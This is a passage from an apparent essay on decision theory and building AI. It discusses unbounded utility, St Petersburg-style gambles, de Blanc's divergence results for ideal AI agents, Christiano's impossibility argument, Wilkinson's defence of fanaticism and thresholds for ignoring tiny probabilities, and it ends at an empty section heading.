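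The record is more mixed than this suggests. Quantum mechanics also permits things that classical physics forbids, such as tunnelling, which Farhi, Guth and Guven hoped would get them past a classical obstacle. Still, finding one loophole is much easier than removing every limit. Endless settlement, for example, would require both that the acceleration end and that protons last, and these are separate questions.

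Their other reply is that infinite value which exists only if physics is wrong need not decide what we do. One reason to follow expected value is that risks even out over many choices. Someone might prefer a certain $100 to a 60% chance of $200, but if they face that choice a hundred times, always gambling has about a 97% chance of leaving them better off. This reason doesn't apply to whether the laws of nature allow infinite value, because that question has only one answer and a loss can't be made up in later rounds.

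This removes one argument for multiplying probabilities by payoffs, but others don't depend on repetition. The best known, von Neumann and Morgenstern's, doesn't support doing so with infinite payoffs either, because one of its axioms excludes infinitely valuable outcomes. The claim that any chance of an infinite payoff outweighs every finite one therefore needs another defence.

Sandberg and Manheim also propose that decisions should ignore any outcome so improbable that no evidence the universe could contain would convince you it had happened. They put the strongest possible evidence at odds of about e^(10^123) to 1. Their rule would dismiss Carlsmith's red button, since Graham's number is far larger than e^(10^123).

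On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader of *The Upper Limit of Value* put the chance that we are wrong about the physical limits on value at more than 0.1%, and argued that this is too high to dismiss as Pascal's mugging. Manheim answered that physics would have to be wrong "in very specific ways". He added that pursuing infinite value would mean staking everything on that small chance and neglecting the very large finite value that almost certainly exists.

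A 0.1% chance that physics is wrong in a way that permits infinite value isn't negligible, but the probability that matters for a decision about AI is lower. People must also be able to use the opening, and the decision must affect whether they do. If each of these has a one in ten chance, the overall probability is one in 100,000. People buy insurance against smaller risks, so this isn't low enough to justify ignoring the possibility, but it is a reason to ask what anyone could usefully do about it today.

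### Reaching a wise future

Carlsmith proposes helping humanity reach "a wise and empowered future" and letting the people there decide what to do about infinite value. They would know which ways of creating it are possible, understand the ethics far better and be much better able to carry out such projects. He would be nervous about anyone who quit a job preventing pandemics to try to break out of a simulation, and he doesn't trust people who have thought about infinity for a few years, including himself, to act well on their conclusions.

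Manheim doubts that the topic deserves even this much attention. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, he argues that ideas can become prominent because they are interesting rather than plausible, so the most exciting ones should face a higher burden of proof. The two disagree less in practice than this suggests, because someone who cared only about finite value would also recommend avoiding extinction and becoming wiser.

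Carlsmith's conclusion supports building AI at some point if a civilisation can't become wise and powerful enough without it. It gives little support to building AI soon, since a later start doesn't make an infinite future smaller. The case for building soon is stronger if waiting is dangerous. If the chance of another catastrophe during the 30-year wait were 15% instead of 2%, waiting would give a 76.5% chance of a flourishing future, compared with 80% for building now.

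People could also gain power from AI before they gain the wisdom to use it well. Carlsmith wants to leave the decision to wiser people, but an AI that locked in its designers' current views about infinity would take it away from them. An AI built to pursue infinite value directly would be worse, because it might sacrifice everything of finite value for a route that doesn't exist.

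## What happens to expected utility when payoffs have no ceiling?

Expected utility can fail to guide choices even when every outcome has finite value. In the St Petersburg gamble, every payoff is finite but the expected utility is infinite, and an agent whose options all have infinite or undefined expected utilities cannot use them to choose. The gamble requires a bank with unlimited funds, but mathematicians and philosophers have since found the same problem in less artificial settings, including an AI learning about its surroundings and people thinking about the long-term future.

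### An AI that considers every computable world

Solomonoff induction, which the reasoner in Yudkowsky's mugging story used, gives some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program could express. AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal AI that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, uses the same idea to predict the results of its actions. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) asked what happens when an agent with such beliefs has an unbounded utility function.

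In his model, the environment is a black box that takes in a whole number and returns another. The agent has tried some inputs and considers every computable rule that fits the results. It now has to choose a new input, and its utility depends on the number that comes back.

De Blanc assumes that every such rule has a positive probability, and that a computer can calculate a positive lower bound on that probability from the rule's program. Halving the probability for each extra bit of program would satisfy this. He also assumes that the utility function is unbounded and computable, or at least as large in absolute value as some function that is both. He proves that, under these assumptions, the expected utility of every untried input fails to converge, meaning that the sum never settles on a finite number as the agent adds more hypotheses.

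As in Pascal's mugging, the reason is that short programs can describe enormous payoffs. A program 1,000 bits long might have a probability of around 2^−1000, or 10^−301. But 1,000 bits are plenty for a program that outputs 10^(10^100), and slightly longer programs can output far larger numbers.

No computable penalty can keep up with this. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs, in an ordered list of all programs. If some computable function f always stayed above B, someone could write a program that finds its own place n in the list, calculates f(n) and outputs it. B(n) would then be at least f(n), which contradicts the assumption that f always stays above B.

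De Blanc turns each record-breaking program into a hypothesis about the box. Under this hypothesis, the box fits every result so far but returns a number whose utility is at least B(n) in absolute value for any new input. A computer can carry out this conversion, so the probabilities shrink only at a computable rate, while B grows faster than any computable function. Utility times probability is therefore at least 1 in absolute value for infinitely many terms of the expected utility sum, so the sum can't converge.

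As with the St Petersburg gamble, diminishing returns don't solve the problem. Even if utility is only the logarithm of the number the box returns, or the logarithm of that logarithm, another program makes the box return a larger number. Among computable utility functions, only bounded ones give finite expected utilities here.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that repeatedly acts and observes, and whose utility depends on everything it will ever observe. Suppose that for any number, some finite sequence of observations would let a computer confirm that utility exceeds it. Then every policy the agent could follow has infinite or undefined expected utility. If a computer could likewise confirm arbitrarily low utility, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. Experience doesn't solve the problem, because the hypotheses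 that cause it fit everything the agent has seen.

The difference in expected utility between two policies also fails to converge. The worlds in this proof unfold the same way whatever the agent does, so they might cancel out when two policies are compared. However, other programs describe worlds that yield a payoff only if the agent turns left at the next step, or only if it turns right, and these don't cancel.

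AIXI avoids the problem because it adds up rewards from a limited range, with weights that have a finite total, so its utility is bounded. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to other utility functions and prove that an optimal policy exists if the function is continuous. Roughly, this means that events far enough in the future make arbitrarily little difference. With finitely many possible observations at each step, a continuous function has a maximum and a minimum, so this extension doesn't cover unbounded functions. For example, a function that counts happy days is not continuous, because later days can add as much as earlier ones.

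De Blanc suggests several possible solutions. An agent could ignore some computable worlds, or care about the world itself instead of its own observations, though its expected utility might still diverge. It could also have a utility function that no computer can calculate. For example, if a history is worth the length of the shortest program that produces it, utility has no ceiling but grows too slowly to outweigh the shrinking probabilities. He thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest solution.

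No person or real AI sums over every computable hypothesis, so these theorems don't imply that any actual system will break down. But they do show that unbounded utility wouldn't work well even for an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power.

### A gamble that is worse than itself

You could blame de Blanc's results on the unusual beliefs of his agents. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an argument that doesn't depend on where an agent's probabilities come from, or even on its having a utility function. *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* shows that preferences between gambles can't meet all three of these conditions:

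- Antisymmetry: you never prefer A to B and also B to A.
- Unbounded utilities: there is an endless sequence of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before.
- Dominance: if you can split two gambles into matching parts with the same probabilities, and every part of the first is worse than its match in the second, then the first gamble is worse.

Suppose an agent values each happy day equally, with no happy days as the baseline. A St Petersburg gamble offers the agent 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on happy days, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. The table compares each prize with a coin toss.

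| Probability | Happy days in the first gamble | Coin toss in the second gamble | Average of the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0 or 3 | 1.5 |
| 1/8 | 3 | 0 or 9 | 4.5 |
| 1/16 | 9 | 0 or 27 | 13.5 |

The coin toss is better in every row, however far the table continues, so by Dominance the second gamble is better. But the second gamble pays 1 day with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, 3 days with probability 1/8, 9 days with probability 1/16, and so on. It pays nothing with probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. The first gamble has the same probabilities, so the agent prefers the gamble to itself, which violates antisymmetry.

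The contradiction arises only if the table goes on forever. If the prizes stopped at 27 days, the coin toss in the last row could not include a larger prize, and the two gambles would differ.

The obvious condition to drop is dominance, for example by having an agent refuse to compare any two gambles with infinite expectations. But the agent would then not care about getting an extra dollar in every possible world, or about doubling the probability of all the good worlds. Christiano thinks someone committed to unbounded utility might do better to stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty, though he admits this is drastic.

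The problem gets worse if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. A much weaker version of Dominance is then enough to produce a contradiction. This version says that if every part of a gamble is better than some fixed outcome, the whole gamble is better than that outcome, and likewise if every part is worse.

Suppose a gamble wins 1 with probability 1/2, loses 3 with probability 1/4, wins 9 with probability 1/8, loses 27 with probability 1/16, and so on forever. These outcomes contribute +0.5, −0.75, +1.125 and −1.6875 to the expected value. If the terms are added in pairs from the start, every pair is negative, so the gamble comes out worse than nothing. But setting the first win aside and pairing the remaining terms in order makes every part positive, and the same gamble comes out better than nothing. An AI that could bring either lasting prosperity or lasting tyranny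 also has possible gains and losses, but this contradiction arises only if neither has a limit.

### Losses you can see coming

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, explain what could go wrong for someone with such preferences. They imagine Lin, who values every dollar equally and has a ticket for a St Petersburg gamble, A. A stranger in another town offers $100 plus a ticket for a separate but identical gamble, B, in exchange for Lin's ticket. The trip costs $50, so the swap seems worthwhile.

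When Lin arrives, she learns that B has paid $16. Her own ticket is still unresolved and is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever B had paid, because B's prize is always finite. She could have known this before leaving, and staying at home would have left her $50 better off for certain.

Planning ahead saves Lin from this trip but costs her money in another case. Suppose the stranger will come to her, tell her what A has paid and then offer to swap it for B if she pays $100. She knows that once she hears A's result, she will want to swap. So she would pay $50 to avoid the meeting, even though she could listen, refuse the swap and keep both her ticket and her $50.

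Under Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, if you would prefer B to A whatever the answer to some question, you should prefer B to A before learning the answer. The usual version covers questions with finitely many possible answers, and Russell and Isaacs extend it to questions with infinitely many. Lin violates the extended version. Whatever A pays, she would rather have B, and whatever B pays, she would rather have A, so under the principle she should prefer each ticket to the other. Russell and Isaacs argue that the main reasons for accepting Savage's version also support theirs. People who violate either version can choose plans that are sure to do worse, pay to avoid information and ignore advice from a better-informed friend who shares their goals.

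A defender of unbounded utility could reply that the principle should exclude gambles that are better than every one of their possible prizes. This restriction avoids the contradiction, but it needs another justification.

The philosopher Vann McGee showed that an agent with unbounded utility can also accept a series of bets that are each favourable but together guarantee a loss. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* recounts his argument. In a simple version, someone flips a coin until it lands heads.

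| Bet | Loses if the first heads is on | Wins if the first heads is on | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flip 1: lose 1 | Flip 2: win 3 | 1/4 |
| 2 | Flip 2: lose 4 | Flip 3: win 9 | 1/8 |
| 3 | Flip 3: lose 10 | Flip 4: win 21 | 1/16 |

Each new bet risks 1 more than the previous bet could win, and can win 1 more than twice what it risks. The bets' expected gains add up to 1/2, but the agent loses exactly 1 overall no matter which flip gives the first heads. If it is flip 3, for example, the agent wins 9 on the second bet and loses 10 on the third. The objection that nobody has time for infinitely many bets doesn't apply if someone offers them all as a single package.

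The extended principle rules out an endless sequence of prospects, each at least twice as good as the last, but it does not show that infinite value is impossible. An agent could rank options first by their chance of one infinitely good outcome, and use finite goods only to break ties, without ever ending up in Lin's position. In *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, Russell (2020) proves that preferences satisfying the principle can always be represented by sequences of bounded utilities, in which earlier entries take priority over later ones. A single eternal Heaven therefore fits the theory better than an endless range of ever longer finite lives.

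Russell and Isaacs are not sure that anyone should accept this. They discuss a Methuselah who says he would prefer any nonzero chance of extra life, however small, to a sure dollar, if the number of extra years were large enough. These preferences seem perfectly reasonable, but they make it possible to construct a St Petersburg gamble for him. McGee argues that if Methuselah's utility were bounded instead, there would be some future date such that he should give up a thousand years of bliss starting then for a Snickers bar today.

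### Does the real future have this shape?

These results matter more if real decisions resemble the St Petersburg gamble. Wilkinson (2022) argues in *The unexpected value of the future* that they all do, at least for anyone who counts lives equally whenever they occur and judges the future by the total value of the lives in it. Such a person has an unbounded utility function. Wilkinson excludes outcomes of infinite value, so the problem comes only from finite ones.

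His main argument starts at a distant date after which we have no specific evidence about what will happen. By then, civilisation might consist of isolated clusters, such as groups of planets too far apart to affect one another. In the simplest case, each cluster is as likely to found a new one in a given year as it is to die out.

Suppose each cluster has about a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of founding another, and the same chance of dying out. If we start with one cluster, the average number stays at one forever. The chance that any cluster remains after a million years is only about one in a thousand, but if any remain, there are about a thousand on average. Each year therefore adds one to the expected number of cluster-years, and the expected total is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. Yet the clusters are all sure to die out eventually, so the actual total is always finite.

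Wilkinson allows that life in these clusters might be bad as well as good. If both are equally likely, the probability density of a large total value v is approximately

p(v) = a / (|v|√|v|)

where a is a constant. He calls this the Aquila game. Under this formula, the chance that total value exceeds v falls in proportion to 1/√v. If v becomes a hundred times larger, the chance of exceeding it falls only tenfold, so the largest outcomes dominate the expectation. The good outcomes contribute +∞ and the bad ones −∞, which leaves the sum undefined. Making good futures more likely than bad ones doesn't help, because both sides are still infinite.

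The assumption of equal rates matters more than Wilkinson suggests. If the yearly chance of dying out is one in a million higher than that of founding, the expected total is a million cluster-years, which is large but finite. If founding is more common than dying out, civilisation has some chance of never ending, and the problem then involves infinite value, which he meant to leave aside.

Uncertainty about the rates can bring the problem back. Thorstad's simplest model, in which humanity faces the same extinction risk r every century, gives an expected future of 1/r centuries. Suppose we think r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20%. Values between 2% and 20% contribute 11.5 centuries to the expectation. Values between 0.2% and 2% are a tenth as likely but give expected futures ten times as long, so they also contribute 11.5 centuries, as does each successive range ten times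 smaller. The total is infinite, even though every value of r above zero gives a finite expected future.

A firm limit on how long civilisation could last would make this sum finite. If the limit were 10^20 centuries, the expected length would be only about 225 centuries. The limit would matter much more if each century were worth more than the last, which might happen while civilisation was still spreading.

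Known physics seems to provide such limits, since the region we can reach contains finite energy. Wilkinson replies that we don't know these limits are real. Perhaps people could create new universes, or keep spreading in some way we haven't thought of, and any chance of this above zero leaves the expectation undefined. He responds similarly to the objection that a single disaster might destroy every cluster at once, saying there is some chance that no such disaster is physically possible.

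These replies are correct, but the conclusion needs more than a chance that physics is wrong. Someone who thought the true limit might be a hundred times higher than physicists believe would still have a finite expectation. To reach the conclusion, they must also think that no finite limit is certain and that the probabilities of ever larger futures fall slowly enough. That view is reasonable, but the evidence doesn't require it.

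### What this does to the choice to build AI

Wilkinson describes choices that change the chance that humanity survives and choices that change what kind of civilisation follows. Building AI could change both, though he doesn't discuss AI.

In the earlier example, waiting 30 years raised the chance of a flourishing future from 80% to 88%. If that future is an Aquila game, then building now, waiting, and never building all have undefined expected values. So the designers can't use expected value to justify any of them. They can't even use it to say that an 88% chance of the game is better or worse than an 80% chance, or that an option is as good as itself.

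Some simple repairs to expected utility work in easier cases. One, relative expectation theory, matches the outcomes of two options by rank (median with median, and so on) and averages the differences. It correctly favours saving a child's life today if the rest of the future stays the same. But it can't compare two options when one makes survival more likely, so it doesn't help with AI.

Wilkinson therefore proposes cutting off equally probable slices of the best and worst outcomes, averaging the rest, and checking which option has the higher average as the slices shrink towards zero. Suppose the future is more likely to be good than bad, and waiting changes only the chance of reaching it. Waiting then beats building now, and its advantage grows about tenfold each time the slices shrink tenfold. This growth has no limit, so no fixed benefit to people alive today could outweigh the advantage.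 Wilkinson says his method supports an even stronger form of longtermism, the view that the best options are often those that most improve the far future.

That is an extreme conclusion to draw from a rule invented to deal with undefined sums. By Christiano's result, the rule must also violate Dominance somewhere if it allows unbounded utility and never ranks a gamble above itself. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) instead gives many such gambles precise infinite values, and argues that this weakens a common case for bounded utility.

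Wilkinson also considers making utility rise more slowly than value. If utility grows with the fourth root of value, the Aquila game has a finite expected utility, and designers could compare all three AI options. The square root, which Cramer used for money, would not be quite enough. But Wilkinson objects that our attitude to risk shouldn't depend on which gambles we face. Expected utility could also diverge again if extreme outcomes were slightly more likely.

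### If extreme outcomes are improbable enough

In the discussion of *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant says that unbounded utility seems basically fine if very good and very bad outcomes are unlikely enough. Mathematically, utility need only be integrable, meaning its average size is finite under the agent's probabilities.

An example in the discussion of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* gives each planet in the universe a utility of 1 and supposes that the chance of exactly n planets is 2^−n. Utility has no ceiling, but its expectation is

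(1 × 1/2) + (2 × 1/4) + (3 × 1/8) + … = 2

New evidence can't make this expectation infinite. If the agent learns something that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true, its expected utility can rise to at most 2,000.

This position is consistent, and the impossibility results don't refute it, because they assume that an agent can compare every possible gamble. The difficulty is that an agent's probabilities have to suit its values. If n planets were worth 3^n instead of n, the same beliefs would give an infinite expectation. Two people with the same evidence might therefore need different beliefs about the size of the universe because they care about different things. Garrabrant also thinks that with Solomonoff's probabilities, only bounded functions are both computable and integrable, which he believes is equivalent to de Blanc's 2007 theorem.

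A "leverage penalty" makes vast payoffs improbable by reducing, in proportion to the number of people at stake, the probability that your decision affects them all. Christiano replies that if a world with 3↑↑↑3 people is possible at all, those people might all be making ordinary decisions that are correlated with yours, in which case even your choice of sandwich would have enormous stakes. He adds that, under his own beliefs, the expected number of happy people already diverges, as the expected payoff of the St Petersburg gamble does.

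The possibility of AI weakens the everyday form of this reply, that enormous payoffs are always wildly improbable. If building AI has a one-in-ten chance of leading to 10^38 happy minds, its payoff is both enormous and fairly likely. But the mathematical form still holds, because a tenth of 10^38 is finite. It would fail only if AI made an endless range of larger futures likely enough that the expected payoff had no finite value. Self-replicating machines make Wilkinson's spreading clusters easier to imagine, but they don't remove the limits that physics seems to set.

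### If only finite gambles arise

All the contradictions above involve gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* explains that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers only gambles with finitely many possible outcomes. Perhaps we never face any other kind. If the region we can affect has finitely many distinguishable states, as Sandberg and Manheim's limit on information implies, any utility function over those states has a highest and a lowest value.

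Christiano asks what unbounded utility could mean if every decision has only finitely many possible outcomes. It could mean that you might face any of infinitely many situations, each offering a different choice with finitely many outcomes. But your parents' choices in raising you affected what you would do in all of those situations, so their decision had infinitely many possible outcomes even if none of yours does.

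Designers are in the same position as the parents. They choose how an AI will behave in situations they can't list in advance, and the AI may design other AIs. Even if each of the AI's choices is a finite gamble, the designers' choice may not be. So the possibility of AI weakens this reply more than the previous one.

Limiting every gamble to a finite list of outcomes also makes the answer depend on where the list stops. If utility is proportional to the number of minds, a one-in-a-million chance of filling the affectable universe with 10^48 minds is worth more than the certainty of filling the Milky Way with 10^36. Designers who left the first possibility off their list would rank the options the other way round. Neither ranking involves a contradiction, but the order depends on whether the list includes a single unlikely outcome.

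### If utility has a ceiling

A bounded utility function keeps every expected utility finite. AI doesn't weaken this mathematical case for a bound, but it makes where to set the bound a practical question.

One critic in the discussion of *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* asks how anyone would find their own ceiling. A low ceiling looks like a failure to care about large numbers, while a high enough one makes no practical difference. Both problems appear if K replaces 50 in the earlier formula for the utility of n happy lives, n/(n + 50). If K is 10^10, a trillion lives provide 99% of the maximum utility, so 10^38 lives are hardly any better. If K is 10^60, utility is almost exactly proportional to n for every future in the report's earlier estimates, and the agent takes the same long-shot bets as one with no ceiling.

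Another critic points out that the value of helping people can depend on how many others exist or have existed, even in the distant past. Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection, because you might have to study ancient Egypt to decide what to do today. The critic thinks this matters little for small improvements, but perhaps more when AI could take us most of the way to the ceiling at once.

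If K is 10^38 and nobody else exists, creating 10^38 happy lives raises utility from 0 to 0.5. If 10^42 happy lives already exist elsewhere in the universe, creating the same 10^38 raises it by only about 0.00000001, 50 million times less. The designers would therefore need to know how many happy lives exist in galaxies they can never reach before they could decide how much risk to accept for a good future.

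Giving the AI a bounded utility function would keep its expected utilities well defined, but the designers' expected utility from building it could still be undefined if their own utility function were unbounded.

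## Should a small chance of a vast payoff decide the matter?

Even when every option has a finite expected utility, maximizing expected utility can lead an agent to give up a certain good for a tiny chance of a vast payoff. Beckstead and Thomas show this with a series of trades that each seem worth making.

### The devil's tickets

You are about to die, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 99.9%. You accept. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², or about 99.8%, and continues to offer swaps. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999.

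| Swaps | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 10^5,000 | 0.7% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

After 50,000 swaps you will almost certainly die that night. Each swap seemed worth making, yet the last ticket seems far worse than the first. You can accept that the last ticket is better, refuse at least one swap, or deny that the last ticket must be better than the first if each ticket is better than the one before it.

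Accepting the last ticket is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. If utility is proportional to years of life, each swap multiplies your expected utility by 9.99, so you never stop swapping. In a dialogue in Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), Satan offers Pascal a coin flip every fifty years. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth suffers excruciating pain until the next offer. If it lands heads, Satan creates an unimaginable number of happy planets. The chance of even one heads in 20 million flips is one in Graham's number. Pascal accepts every time because the prize is large enough to outweigh those odds, and humanity almost certainly spends a billion years in agony.

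Denying that improvements add up means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. You could then prefer each ticket to the one before it and still prefer the first to the last. But the devil could sell you the first ticket back for a fee and start again. You also couldn't say where to stop, because you would always prefer some other ticket to the one you hold. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour giving up transitivity, but they think it is fair to find that option more attractive after seeing the others.

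### Refusing a good trade

An agent with a bounded utility function refuses one of the swaps. If n years of life are worth n/(n + 50), it accepts five swaps, which give it a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years, and then refuses a 99.4% chance of a million years. It would also refuse a 99.4% chance of any longer life.

Someone might defend this by saying that even a slightly smaller chance of 100,000 years is a serious loss. Beckstead and Thomas reply with a case where the original payoff is already unlikely. A raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and an agent refuses to exchange it for a 9.9% chance of saving any number. They then change the raffle in steps. The first new version has a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 0.1% chance of saving 999. Each later version multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts one from the smaller. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9%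 chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody, so the agent refuses to exchange the original for it. The agent must therefore reject at least one of the changes, even though each is 99 times as likely to bring a huge gain as to lose a single life.

A ceiling can also make an agent strangely cautious at ordinary odds. Suppose 10^10 years of happy life is already extremely close to the ceiling, and a fair coin toss gives the agent that much on heads. The agent may then refuse to increase the payoff on heads to 10^80 years if doing so adds one second of misery on tails.

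A ceiling on utility doesn't rule out every long shot either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians describe an equally good past but can't quite exclude a conspiracy to hide past horrors. If the history is accurate, the world is already close to the ceiling and further benefits add almost nothing. So an agent with a bounded utility function might choose an action that helps a few people if the conspiracy is real over one that helps everyone if it isn't.

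Uncertainty about values can also bring fanaticism back. Suppose you are 99% confident that the right utility function is bounded and give a 1% chance to an unbounded one. If you take a weighted average of the two, the average is also unbounded, and you become a fanatic. Beckstead and Thomas derive this from fairly weak assumptions, though you could avoid fanaticism by following only the theory you find most likely.

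### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson (2022), *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that the alternatives to letting a small chance of a vast payoff decide are worse. He compares spending $2,000 on mosquito nets, which is certain to save one life, with spending it on research that might let blissful minds survive in the very distant future. Even if the research has only a one in 10^100 chance of success, he thinks it is the better choice if enough lives are at stake, and the number need not be infinite.

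Most people find it absurd to let a small chance of a vast payoff decide the matter, but Wilkinson doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

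He also argues that the ranking of gambles shouldn't depend on scale. If you prefer one gamble to another, you should still prefer it when every outcome becomes twice as valuable. Bounded utility breaks this rule. An opponent of fanaticism can keep the rule only by accepting that at some point a tiny difference in probability matters more than any difference in value, so that a trivial benefit is better than an astronomical one that is very slightly less likely.

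His most original argument concerns events nobody can change. Suppose one option saves a life for certain and a second has a one-in-a-million chance of saving a vast number. An opponent of fanaticism thinks the second option is no better. But you are also unsure how much value the rest of history contains, including the ancient Indus Valley civilisation, which archaeologists know little about.

The safe option can bring the total value of the world up to a given target only if the rest of history falls short of it by one life or less. The long shot has a one-in-a-million chance of making up any of a vast range of larger shortfalls. If your uncertainty about the rest of history is wide enough, the long shot gives you a better chance of reaching every target. A very weak principle called stochastic dominance then implies that the long shot is better.

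Yet suppose you studied the Indus Valley for years and learned exactly how much value it contained. With the uncertainty gone, you would again think the long shot no better, whatever the amount. So you would have to prefer the long shot today while knowing that more research would certainly change your mind. Wilkinson finds this more irrational than fanaticism.

But fanatics can be inconsistent in the same way, as Lin was with her St Petersburg tickets. Kosonen finds that fanaticism is false if we accept both stochastic dominance and a principle against preferences that any new information would overturn. A fanatic could limit the principle to simpler gambles, but opponents could then ask for their own exceptions. Wilkinson's argument shows that rejecting fanaticism has drawbacks, but not that they are worse than the drawbacks of accepting it.

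### How long a chain could AI offer?

The devil's chain soon exceeds what physics seems to allow. The highest earlier estimate for the affectable universe was 10^48 digital minds. About 10^10 people are alive today, so a chain of tenfold increases could have at most 38 steps. Suppose each step is a more powerful generation of AI that multiplies the number of happy minds by ten but carries some risk of extinction. The last column shows where an agent with a bounded utility function stops if it values n minds at n/(n + 10^10).

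| Extinction risk per step | Chance of surviving all 38 steps | Steps the bounded agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 3 |
| 1% | 68% | 2 |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1 |
| 50% | About 4 in a trillion | 0 |

An agent that values every mind equally takes all 38 steps in every row, since a tenfold gain outweighs any risk below 90%. At 0.1% risk per step, this doesn't look absurd, and the bounded agent looks worse because it turns down 10^35 times as many minds to avoid another 3.4 percentage points of risk. But at 10% per step, fanaticism leads to almost certain extinction, even though physics limits the payoff.

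### Is AI a Pascal's mugging?

If advanced AI has a one in ten chance of transforming the future, the comparison with Pascal's mugger fails, because people don't normally ignore a one in ten chance of something important. The mugger can also raise his offer in response to the odds, whereas the payoff from AI is limited by the size of the reachable universe.

But that one in ten is the chance that the future is transformed, not the chance that a particular person's work changes the result. A government or leading developer might change the chance of success by several percentage points, but a single donor or researcher has far less influence.

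Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, estimates how much spending on AI safety would lower the risk of extinction. According to *Summary*, a forum post about the paper, she assumes that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction within a century and that $1 billion of safety work would remove one hundredth of that risk. The $1 billion would therefore lower the risk by 1 in 100,000, and a $10,000 share would lower it by 1 in 10 billion. The same $10,000 spent on mosquito nets would save about 2.5 lives.

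The long shot therefore saves more lives in expectation even if a donor doesn't count digital minds or people in other galaxies. If 11 billion people live on Earth at any time, each for 80 years, and humanity lasts another 87,000 years, there will be 12 trillion future people. A 1 in 10 billion chance of saving them is worth 1,200 lives in expectation, 480 times as many as the nets would save.

The weakest part of this estimate may be the assumption that the research lowers the risk, because safety research could also make AI more useful and speed up its development. Suppose the $10,000 has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by the amount Kosonen assumes and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected gain falls to 24 lives, and if the two chances are reversed, it becomes an expected loss of 24. When a payoff is this large, a small bias in judging whether the work helps can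 affect a donor's choice more than everything the donor knows about mosquito nets.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

Some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a threshold. In the eighteenth century, Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 would die on a given day, which most people don't worry about. Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768. Kosonen's $1 billion of safety work has an effect of 1 in 100,000, so it would count under Condorcet's threshold but not Buffon's.

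Whether an event falls below the threshold also depends on how finely you describe it. *Summary* notes that the chance of an asteroid destroying humanity on 4 January 2055 is below any reasonable threshold, while the chance of a pandemic doing so this century is not. You could split a 10% chance of a transformed future into a million equally likely versions, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million, but ignoring all of them would mean ignoring the full 10% chance.

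Tail discounting avoids this by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring a small slice at each end. It would ignore a one-in-a-million chance of filling the affectable universe, but not a 10% chance of filling the Milky Way. Kosonen argues that it wouldn't ignore extinction either, because there is a reasonable chance of both worse and better futures.

But ignoring chances below a threshold causes problems. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a chance of 10^80 good lives, if it fell just below the threshold, would count for less than a chance of one good life just above it. Fanaticism also returns in a slightly milder form above the threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize still beats any guaranteed good.

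Ignoring small probabilities also causes problems when a gamble has stages. Suppose you ignore chances below 1 in 10,000, and you have a 1 in 100 chance of reaching a second round, where you can either save one life for certain or take a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a billion. At the start, the chance of saving the billion is 1 in 100,000, so you ignore it and would pay to commit yourself to saving the one life. If you reach the second round, the chance has risen to 1 in 1,000, so you would pay again to undo the commitment. Kosonen regards money pumps of this general kind as a difficult challenge for anyone who ignores small probabilities.

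You could also apply the threshold to the chance that your own action makes a difference, which would rule out most individual work on AI risk. Kosonen replies that many people reasoning this way could collectively fail. Suppose an asteroid is approaching and 100,000 people each have a cheap missile with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of stopping it. Each missile's chance is below Buffon's threshold, so nobody who applies it fires. If everyone fires, the chance of stopping the asteroid is more than 99%. She suggests we should consider what the group can achieve.

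A reader of the post objects that a utilitarian should choose among the available options, and can't control what everyone else does. That seems right, but it doesn't justify the threshold. Ordinary expected utility gives a reason to fire, since a 1 in 20,000 chance of saving humanity is worth a cheap missile. People need to consider the group's probability only if they have already decided to ignore their own.

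### Penalising claims to unusual influence

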